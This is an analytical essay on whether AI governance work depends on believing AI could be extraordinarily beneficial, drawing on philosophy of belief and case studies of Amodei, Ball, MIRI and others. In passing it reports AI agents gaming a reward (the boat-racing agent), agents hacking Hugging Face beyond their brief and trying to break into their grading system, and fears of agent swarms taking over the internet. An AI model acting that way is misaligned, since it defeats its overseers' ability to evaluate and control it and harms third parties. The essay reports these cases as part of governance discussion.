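# Does Working on AI Governance Require Believing That AI Could Be Extraordinarily Beneficial?

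## What does the claim say, and what would it mean to need this belief?

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, together with the work of studying or building them. The field is broad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "policymaker" to cover lawmakers, national security officials, standards bodies and decision-makers inside AI companies. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe listed current policy problems including surveillance, autonomous weapons, loans, criminal sentencing and self-driving cars.

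The daily work varies just as much. A civil servant drafts a law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents. An engineer at a public institute tests whether a new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. A campaigner tries to change what legislators worry about. For example, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, criticises both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism for polarising the debate. These people need different skills, and it would be a little surprising if they all needed the same conviction about the future.

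The benefit requirement is the claim that effective AI governance work depends on believing that AI could be extraordinarily beneficial. The humility argument for it is that nobody can know how AI will turn out, so the people who govern it must accept that it could turn out extraordinarily well. The bias objection is that requiring this belief skews people's assessment of risk and excludes sceptics.

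No well-known text states the requirement in this form. It is a reconstruction from milder statements and should not be attributed to the people who made them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people debate AI risk, the bloggers Rudolf and Florence urge readers to think about the future they want as well as the one they fear. This is partly because they suspect that dwelling on catastrophe could help bring it about. *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the same site, defends theories of ideal AI governance as an aid to planning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei says that fear is not enough of a motive and that "we need hope as well". All of these recommend thinking hard about the good outcome. That is much weaker than claiming that someone who doubts the good outcome cannot draft a decent incident-reporting law.

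### How large is "extraordinarily"?

AI that files tax returns, handles parcel returns and makes programmers faster is useful in an ordinary way. A person can expect all of that, and a fair amount of economic growth, without believing that AI could be extraordinarily beneficial.

*Machines of Loving Grace* makes the larger idea more specific. In the essay, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts from "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", takes its arrival for granted, and asks what happens in the five to ten years afterwards.

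Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. Amodei infers that the main shortage is talent, and guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He doesn't guess much higher than tenfold because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

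Assuming that AI speeds up biological progress tenfold, Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by perhaps 95%, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. These predictions depend almost entirely on the tenfold figure, which is a guess, and Amodei admits that he had no rigorous method for making them.

Amodei is less confident outside medicine. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will automatically favour peace and democracy, and he offers few clear answers on work and meaning. The whole essay describes the world "if everything goes right", so even Amodei does not treat it as a forecast of what will happen by default.

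Someone could hold the belief without accepting all of this. Amodei remarks that the world would change enormously even if biology were the only field to speed up, so a fair threshold seems to be gains about as large as the medical ones, reaching a large share of humanity within a decade or two of powerful AI.

People who believe in AI's benefits and people who believe in its risks share some assumptions. When Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel, he kept the same definition of powerful AI. Much of the belief in extraordinary benefits is a belief about what machines will be able to do. Someone who fears that very capable AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, already shares that belief. The two groups still disagree about whether people will keep control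 of the machines and spread the gains.

### Possible, likely enough to matter, or expected

The meaning of "could be" ranges in strength. At its weakest, it means only that nothing anyone knows rules the outcome out. At its strongest, people use it as a polite way of saying "probably will be", and they plan around that outcome.

A middle reading between these uses the idea of a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Eric Schwitzgebel's entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it through betting. If you think a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, your credence that it is open is 0.75, and you should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. On this reading, AI "could be" extraordinarily beneficial if your credence that it will be is high enough to change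 at least one of your decisions. How high that is depends on the decision. A 1% chance of rain wouldn't change your plans for a picnic, but a 1% chance that a ladder will collapse is a good reason to find another ladder.

It is easy to agree that AI could be extraordinarily beneficial, but little follows from that possibility alone. AI could also be extraordinarily harmful, or it could disappoint everyone. It is a mistake to treat someone's agreement that the benefits are possible as agreement to give them a lot of weight. A conclusion that depends on expecting the benefits needs an argument for more than their possibility.

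### Believing, hoping and accepting

Outright belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Schwitzgebel describes a possible counterexample to defining it as a credence above some threshold, such as 0.95. Someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may simply believe that their son is at school, with much less confidence. If this is right, we cannot tell what a person believes from their credence alone.

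Believing that extraordinary benefits from AI are possible is also different from believing that they are likely. You can be certain that they are possible and still give them a 2% chance of happening. People who ask whether you "believe in" the benefits of AI rarely make clear which belief they mean.

Hope is a different attitude. On the standard account, as Claudia Blöser and Titus Stahl describe it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible. Nearly all versions set no minimum probability, so a person can hope without being optimistic, although a few philosophers argue that *rational* hope requires more than a bare possibility. Critics of the standard account point out that two people may want the same thing and rate its chances equally, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Philip Pettit suggested that the more substantial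 kind of hope consists in acting as if the outcome had a good chance. Adrienne Martin replied that hopeful people do not usually pretend the odds are better than they are, but judge them good enough to try.

Amodei's "we need hope as well" is a much weaker requirement than expecting the benefits, since someone can hope for an outcome they think very unlikely. But hope, unlike credence, also includes wanting the outcome. Amodei concedes that some people may not find this future desirable at all. Someone who dislikes the idea of 150-year lives, or of an economy that no longer needs human labour, might think this future quite likely and not hope for it.

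The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, distinguished belief, which is involuntary, from acceptance, which is a chosen policy of using a proposition as a premise when deciding what to do. An employer can reasonably ask staff to accept a premise, but cannot sensibly order them to find it convincing. A health ministry might tell its staff to plan for many effective new drugs to arrive suddenly, and a sceptic could write that plan well, just as an emergency planner can write a plan for a dam failure that nobody expects.

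A person can also accept a proposition for one purpose but not another. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that this can be reasonable and is more than pretence. It is also possible to believe something without accepting it. In an example of Bratman's that Schwitzgebel retells, you may believe that a ladder is steady and still refuse to take that as settled until you have checked it, because a fall could hurt you badly. Similarly, the engineer testing a model may privately believe that AI will cure most diseases and keep that belief out of the test entirely.

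In everyday English, "accept" can mean either conceding that something is possible or agreeing to plan on it. The humility argument relies on this word in the phrase "must accept that it could", so people who agree with it may be agreeing to quite different things.

### What kind of need?

"Requires" might mean that the work is impossible without the belief. This is a strong claim, and a single person who does the work well without the belief would refute it. Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute makes this reading look unpromising, because Dafoe thought that people could see the value of the field whether they cared mainly about today's policy problems or about risks and opportunities much further off.

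A more modest version of the claim is that the work tends to go worse without the belief. One brilliant sceptic wouldn't refute this, because it is a claim about averages. Testing it would require comparing people or teams, and the answer could differ from job to job. For example, doubt about AI's benefits seems more likely to hamper someone designing a scheme to share them than someone checking whether a model can write malware.

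The need might instead be social. Perhaps sceptics could do the work, but nobody lets them in or listens to them once they are there. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) describes policy and legal discussions in which people who raise doubts apologise for sounding sceptical and insist that they are not sceptics. In Salvaggio's account, the apology seems to give them credibility. This is one observer's impression, and the belief at issue was that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) is on its way, not that AI could bring large benefits. Still, it is a plausible account of how a belief can become a condition of acceptance in a group. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen calls a belief "groupish" when its function is to signal that you belong, which it can do whether or not it is true.

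If AI governance did work like this, newcomers would "need" the belief as a condition of entry, as diners at some restaurants need a jacket. That would be a reason to examine the requirement, but not a reason to think the belief is correct or useful to the work.

### An official at five per cent

Suppose a health ministry official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will bring benefits on Amodei's scale within twenty years. She might reach that figure by multiplying three estimates: a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives in that time, a 50% chance that, if it does, people avoid catastrophe and keep control of it, and a 20% chance that, if both happen, the gains are as large as the essay describes.

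She believes outright that the benefits are possible, but she does not expect them. If she would like them to happen, then on the standard account she hopes for them, though someone who thinks hope must show in a person's conduct might look at how she spends her time before agreeing. Whether she accepts the benefits as a premise depends on what she is working on.

Whether 5% is enough to matter also depends on the task. Suppose preparing the drug regulator for a rush of new medicines costs £10 million and would be worth £1 billion if the rush came. A 5% chance of £1 billion is worth £50 million on average, so she should go ahead, and her credence has changed what she does. But she would write the incident-reporting law on her desk the same way whether her credence was zero, 5% or 50%.

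If the requirement means that nobody can do this work without expecting extraordinary benefits, she doesn't meet it, and a competent draft of that law from her would be evidence against it. If it means only that a person must not rule the benefits out, she and almost everyone else meet it.

People with very different views could also arrive at her figure. One colleague might think that AI will probably end in disaster. This colleague is 95% sure that powerful AI is coming, gives people a 6% chance of keeping control of it, and is 90% sure that the gains would be extraordinary if they did. Another might think that powerful AI will probably never arrive, giving it a 6% chance, but be 95% sure that people would control it if it did and 90% sure that the gains would then be extraordinary. Both end up at about 5%, so any reading of the benefit requirement that depends only on the credence treats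 them alike.

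## Do the people who work on AI governance hold this belief?

The strictest reading of the benefit requirement fails if even one person does AI governance well without believing that AI could be extraordinarily beneficial. That person is harder to find than you might expect, because many people who sound gloomy or dismissive about AI still think it could do a great deal of good. But someone can lack the belief without rejecting it, for example because they have never wondered whether AI will cure cancer.

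For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts at companies, universities and civil society groups. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit it. But the statements were about company practices, so the survey didn't measure how many of the 51 expected AI to be extraordinarily beneficial. Individuals' public statements and actions are better evidence of whether they hold this belief.

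### People who build AI and fear it

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called himself "a true technology optimist" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech to a conference in Berkeley, but he used the phrase in an unusual sense that doesn't clearly express this belief. For Clark, a technology pessimist thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, and an optimist thinks that people can build it, perhaps soon. He is also optimistic about getting AI to work with people and for them. He doesn't mention cures or growth rates, and he says that he is also "deeply afraid".

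Clark is afraid partly because AI systems seem to develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and those goals can differ from what their makers wanted. He recalls an AI agent that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, which was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same barrel over and over, setting the boat on fire each time, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same problem. He also worries that AI has begun to help design its successors.

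Clark proposes that the public force AI companies to disclose more. He says people who worry about jobs should demand economic data, people who worry about children's mental health should demand monitoring, and people who worry about misaligned systems should demand details about them. You could argue for all of this from fear alone, but leaving the benefits out of one speech doesn't mean he lacks the belief.

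Clark had made a related proposal four years earlier with Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher. Their paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) urged governments to measure the abilities and effects of AI systems for themselves. Whittlestone is hard to place in any camp. In 2020 she and Carina Prunkl argued that the usual division of concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" mixes up separate questions, such as how certain an effect is and how extreme it would be. Neither paper bases the case for measurement on how good AI will turn out to be.

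Amodei's belief is much easier to establish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that this kind of benefit is why he has worked on AI for twelve years. He then argues for slowing down. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

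Amodei's other reason is an incident in July, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

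Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November the company had started working with embedded evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

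Amodei holds the belief in full and can point to a governance result. His example is compatible with the claim that governance work requires the belief, but gives it little support, since the evaluators would be just as useful to someone who expected only trouble from AI. The belief matters more to his rejection of a complete pause, which he calls undesirable partly because it would delay AI's benefits. He also cites the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first and his view that companies can build AI safely.

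In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good question about who should be in charge, but it gives little reason to doubt that Amodei believes in AI's benefits, which he has written about for years.

### A sceptic about regulation

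Dean Ball expects a great deal from AI but has opposed most of the rules that other people have proposed for it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80% or perhaps 90%. He thought it unlikely that an AI would turn on humanity. He argued that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI that wanted power would probably try to create economic value instead of starting a war.

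Ball's view of the benefits is mixed. *How I Approach AI Policy*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts faster drug development and solutions to major unsolved problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. He expects historians to call the years from 2025 to 2035 a renaissance, but warns that most people may not enjoy living through it. He told 80,000 Hours that economic output would be much higher by 2040, but that people might not be better off, because AI could upset the balance between capital and labour that has let ordinary people share in growth. He mentioned evidence, which historians dispute, that early farmers were shorter and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers before them.

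He spent five months in the White House in 2025 and was the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but supported its successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025.

Ball had said publicly that he would reconsider if AI models learned to reflect and catch their own mistakes. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and after using it for a few weeks he decided it was what he had described. He became more confident that the risks were real and so more willing to accept a law. Judging by his own account, his opinion of AI's benefits played no part in the switch.

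Ball also largely separates what he believes from what he will recommend. He would bet in financial markets on his picture of the future, but he told 80,000 Hours that being 60 or 70% confident in it would not be enough to justify policies that affect many people. Laws are hard to undo, and he notes in Hyperdimensional that SB 1047 would have set a computing-power threshold that was already out of date when the governor vetoed the bill. Like Bratman's person on the ladder, Ball believes something without accepting it as a premise. This suggests that even if we knew exactly what everyone in the field believed about AI's benefits, we would not know what they would recommend.

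OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). In an October lecture at Harvard, he came closer than anyone else discussed here to saying that AI governance work requires believing AI could be extraordinarily beneficial. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he expected AI-related cyberattacks to get worse and said, "What we lack instead is a positive vision for our institutional future". But he meant a vision of how people could keep running their own companies and governments, and someone could want that very badly while expecting AI's benefits to be modest.

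Ball can't serve as the counterexample. He doubts that the gains will reach most people, but he clearly thinks that they could be enormous.

### People who expect a catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, seems a better place to look. Barnett and Scher, who are both on its technical governance team, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the present course of AI development will quite likely end in human extinction. They want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, including ways for governments to find and monitor the specialised chips that AI developers need. The Off Switch could then lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers have good grounds to think they can continue safely, which might take decades.

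Even so, they see some value in AI. When they compare four possible futures, they list "Slow AI benefits" as a drawback of the Halt and fast economic benefit as an advantage of leaving companies mostly alone. They also say a more mature field could eventually develop the technology with proper caution. They don't say how large the benefits would be, but they expect machines at least as capable as the ones Amodei describes.

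Barnett and Scher therefore don't expect extraordinary benefits on the current path, but they leave room for them on a different one. They also argue that an Off Switch would be worth having for people who don't share their fears, since governments could use it against terrorism and other national security threats. If they are right, people could build it without agreeing about the risks or benefits of AI. But the paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, so it's difficult to say yet whether the work is effective.

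By the autumn of 2026 this kind of alarm had spread well beyond MIRI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described how the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew attention to the industry's fears in September. After Amodei published his essay that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

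Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and says it's time to pause. He uses the number, which he doesn't claim is precise, to convey that several basic disagreements about AI are unresolved and that nobody should count on resolving them before it is too late to change course.

Irving is an important case because he was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He puts the chance that everyone dies at 50%, so he can't also think it more likely than not that AI will be extraordinarily beneficial. If he held roughly the same view while he was at the institute, his case would count against the claim that AI governance work requires expecting extraordinary benefits. But he published the estimate after he had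 left, and someone with his view could still think that the other 50% includes extraordinarily good outcomes.

Five days later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter to people at the leading companies, asking those who put safety first to leave (Bengio, 2026). He admits that for years he played down the dangers because he needed to believe that his work was harmless in order to keep doing it. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme against people, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio won this support with an argument that starts from danger, but he is trying to build a safer version of the same technology, so it would be strange to say he doesn't believe in its benefits.

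The letter also repeats Coxon's comment to *TIME* that many of his former colleagues had resigned themselves to the race. He said they were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even though they saw a decent chance of the whole thing spiralling out of control. This is one person's description of one workplace, but if it's accurate, people can keep doing safety work without feeling hopeful.

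### People who expect less

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that both the hopes and the fears about AI are exaggerated. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They say that turning new AI methods into products is slower than developing them, and that getting people and organisations to change how they work is slower still. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the whole layout. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

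They worry about accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power, but doubt that a superintelligence will seize control. Their main proposal is that governments make society more resilient to many kinds of shocks instead of trying to restrict who can build powerful models. In early 2024, they and a large group of colleagues urged policymakers to judge openly released models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add beyond what people can already do with other tools. The US government's report on such models that July took the same approach and recommended monitoring them but not restricting them for the time being.

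They lack the belief if it means expecting gains on Amodei's scale within a decade or two. But electricity was extraordinarily beneficial in the end, so someone defending the requirement could say that anybody who compares AI to electricity meets it. The requirement would then be too loose to distinguish Amodei from two of the best-known critics of his kind of forecast.

Advocacy groups that doubt the industry's promises often set aside the question of benefits. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the public should care less about whether a chatbot is useful than about how much power its owner has. The institute's directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, previously advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator.

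In 2021, AlgorithmWatch and more than a hundred other groups asked the European Union to make organisations assess how high-risk AI would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 puts this duty on public bodies and some companies. Many others wanted the rule too, so it is impossible to say how much AlgorithmWatch contributed. Its case for the rule was about people whom an automated system might treat unfairly, and that case is equally strong however beneficial AI turns out to be.

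### Scepticism as a social problem

Salvaggio's account of people apologising for their scepticism in policy meetings is testimony about what it takes to fit in. He adds that people who think AGI is inevitable have shaped the vocabulary of these meetings, and that using other words marks you as an outsider. He says you can doubt that AGI is coming and still seem serious, but people may dismiss you as unhelpful if you insist that everyone admit how implausible it is.

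Ball describes the opposite pressure. He writes in Hyperdimensional that talking seriously about much more powerful future systems could get a person branded an outcast in much of polite society. The two accounts are less than a month apart. Both could easily be true, since a conference about AGI and a dinner in Washington are different settings, but together they make it hard to believe that the field has a single entry requirement.

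Salvaggio's technical premises have not held up well. In October 2025 he called the evidence for a path to AGI flimsy and argued that many apparent improvements were tricks of presentation. Drawing on his experience as an artist, he described the machine as "hopelessly stupid". A year later, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) reported that advanced AI systems had found critical security flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. Better presentation doesn't explain those discoveries or what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

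His observation about the apologies still holds, because people can be pressured to agree with something true. His worry about corporate power also doesn't depend on AI being stupid. He would like AI policymakers to learn from the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and whose failings helped to change how companies build cars. But he doesn't point to a governance result of his own, so he can't show that someone without the belief does the work well.

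### A cleaner counterexample

Most of these cases are difficult because the people have thought hard about AI's future and so have complicated views. It's easier to find people who had no view at all.

In 2008 Illinois passed a law on biometric data after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. Its customers had reason to wonder what would happen to their data. The law requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union used it to sue Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs taken from the internet. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide.

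This was effective AI governance, and the legislators who made it possible were thinking about fingerprints in shops. Their work is very unlikely to have depended on a belief that AI could end disease. AI governance includes laws that shape how people use AI, even if the legislators didn't know that their law would one day restrict an AI company. Even if the term covered only people who knew they were working on AI governance, it would include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have spent years on AI policy without expecting anything like Amodei's compressed century.

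The strict claim is therefore false if the belief means expecting extraordinary benefits. If it means only thinking that they are possible, Narayanan and Kapoor don't provide a counterexample, because they don't say that such benefits are impossible. The Illinois legislators still do, because they wrote the law without having to consider whether AI could do extraordinary things, though they might well have agreed that it could if someone had asked them in 2008.

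## Does epistemic humility support the requirement?

Epistemic humility means recognising the limits of what you know and letting those limits govern how confident you are and what you do. It's an appealing basis for the benefit requirement, because nobody can say what will follow from transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Written out in steps, the humility argument runs:

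1. Nobody can now know how transformative AI will turn out.
2. So nobody may rule out extraordinary benefits.
3. Whoever governs a technology should keep open every outcome that nobody can rule out.
4. So whoever governs AI should believe that it could be extraordinarily beneficial.

### From ignorance to belief

The opening premise is true only if it means that nobody can be certain, because people do have evidence. They know a good deal about what AI systems can already do, how long drug trials take and how governments have handled earlier technologies. Amodei's tenfold speed-up of biology is a guess, but biologists can argue about it.

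You can rule out some outcomes without knowing which one will happen. For example, you can know that a horse that isn't running won't win the Grand National, even if you have no idea which horse will. So the argument from epistemic humility also needs the claim that nobody has good grounds for ruling out extraordinary benefits. To rule them out, someone would have to show that AI will stop improving too soon to produce them, or that better AI won't lead to cures and economic growth.

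In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concedes that AI progress will level off eventually, but says there is no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, including just below human ability. This leaves open whether very capable machines would do people much good. Still, it's hard to justify putting the chance of extraordinary benefits at exactly zero, so the claim that nobody may rule them out seems right, mainly because of what people have learned about AI rather than what they don't know.

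"Keep open" is less clear. It could mean only that officials shouldn't treat an outcome as impossible, which takes no effort. It could also mean that they should prepare for the outcome, but nobody can prepare for everything that might happen. Health ministries shouldn't budget for aliens making contact next year, for example, even though nobody can rule it out.

Perhaps it means that officials should avoid measures that would make an outcome unreachable. This is more sensible, but keeping one outcome reachable can rule out another. The moratorium that Barnett and Scher want could put AI cures out of reach for decades, and racing ahead would rule out nearly everything if it ended in catastrophe. An official who can't keep both options fully open has to judge how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, and the humility argument doesn't help her judge either.

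The argument then moves from what officials do to what they believe. Illinois's biometric law left plenty of room for medical AI, although the lawmakers who wrote it were thinking about fingerprints. A planner can also assume large benefits without believing in them. The argument shows only that someone who considers the question shouldn't be sure that extraordinary benefits are impossible, which is the weakest sense of "could be".

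The same premises equally support the conclusion that people who govern AI should believe it could be catastrophic, or that its benefits could be ordinary, like those of the spreadsheet. If humility makes one of these three beliefs a condition of the work, it makes all of them conditions. A defender might reply that people in AI governance already think constantly about catastrophe and need reminding only of the benefits. That could be true of some offices, but it is a claim about what those people neglect and would need to be checked.

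In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio started from much the same ignorance and argued for caution. He wrote that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and that humility about this leads to the precautionary principle, roughly that people should hold back from something that might do grave harm until they have strong evidence that it's safe. He also granted that humanity could well benefit immensely if people learned to control such systems and stopped anyone from abusing the systems' power.

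Humility alone doesn't justify Bengio's call for precaution either. He also needs the value judgement that extinction would be far worse than a delay in curing cancer. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a similar judgement in the words "high-stakes". Its author complains that other philosophers dismiss AI risk without making clear whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't, and finds both positions unreasonable.

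### Does ignorance make the outcomes equally likely?

Someone might argue that if we have no idea whether AI will be wonderful, ordinary or catastrophic, we should give each a credence of one third, which would be more than enough to plan on. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which is that you should give two possibilities the same credence when you have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle works well for a coin you know nothing about.

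In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a simple case in which the principle goes wrong. You know only that she is about to take a book from her shelf and that each book's cover is a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a credence of 1/2. If you divide them into ten possible colours, it gives red 1/10, even though you have learned nothing more about the shelf.

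The same thing happens with AI:

| How someone lists the outcomes | Credence in extraordinary benefits | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary benefits; anything else | 1/2 | Not listed separately |
| Extraordinary benefits; ordinary results; catastrophe | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Extraordinary benefits; ordinary results; extinction; survival with permanent loss of control | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Extraordinary gains in medicine only; extraordinary gains across the economy; ordinary results; catastrophe | 1/2 | 1/4 |

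Suppose a programme costs £40 million and will be worth £100 million if the extraordinary benefits arrive and nothing if they don't. At a credence of 1/2 it's worth £50 million on average, so the ministry should fund it. At 1/3 it's worth about £33 million, so the ministry shouldn't. An official could get whichever answer she wanted by rewriting the list of possibilities.

Greaves notes that this would hardly matter in practice if people could always tell which division was the natural one. They can with a coin, but it's hard to see what would make any of these lists the natural way to divide up the future of AI. Some outcomes, such as AI curing most diseases and also keeping a dictatorship in power forever, don't fit any of the lists.

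A list can also leave out a possibility altogether. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that such an omission doesn't widen the error bars, because the analysis has no place for the missing possibility. (Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the article's prose under his direction.) He uses the old example of a turkey whose farmer feeds it every morning. The turkey grows more confident each day that it will be fed the next morning, until the farmer kills it for the holiday.

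### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) gave the best-known defence of agnosticism about AI. He argued that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects, just as nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which human extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other specific future. He also warned that people get gloomier the longer they discuss such futures, because it's easier to picture everything blowing up than how a complicated world would hold together. He advised people to "take the plunge" with AI.

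In the same essay, Cowen predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, so he wasn't agnostic about everything. He could say that his agnosticism covers only detailed scenarios, and that this prediction describes a broad pattern, like the long record of inventions that turned out well. But then his optimism comes from that record, and someone could dispute whether AI belongs with those inventions.

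Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). He described the fallacy as reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He said he couldn't work out the strongest version of Cowen's case, so he answered three possible versions.

One version relies on base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. There is no base rate for that, but nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. With AI, one person can point out that none of a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity. Another can answer that about a dozen human ancestors each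 gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped them out. The first comparison suggests a risk of 0% and the second suggests 100%, so anyone who relies on base rates has to argue for one comparison over the other.

Another version relies on counting scenarios. If the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders in search of uranium or any of a hundred other things, and only one item on the list is "they kill everyone", the danger seems to be 1%. Alexander objects that the items aren't equally likely or equally specific, the same problem as with the books and their colours. The remaining version treats any unproven claim as certainly false. He compares it to early assurances that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had done the studies.

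All of this applies to benefits too. It would be a mistake to reason that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will be wonderful. Anyone who uses the humility argument to support *expecting* extraordinary benefits makes this mistake.

Alexander's rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance of being true. But someone equally uncertain about whether AI will be extraordinarily beneficial, ordinary or catastrophic can't give each outcome 50%, because the total would be 150%. The rule does support his broader point that anyone who gives a different number should explain why. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and complained that "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

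By June 2026 his numbers had changed. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, given how much companies currently do for safety. If humanity survives that, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. Assuming that AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed, the two risks together come to about 44%. The remaining 56% covers both extraordinary benefits and futures in which people avoid disaster but gain much less.

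### No option of standing still

Cowen's best defence works even if ignorance doesn't make anything safe. He imagines a critic asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and he answers that we can't stay at the airport. Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, which he thinks is ending with or without AI. The choice, in his view, is whether to get something in return for the upheaval. AI might bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity's survival. He also thinks that waiting would hand the lead to China and that international cooperation on AI is unrealistic.

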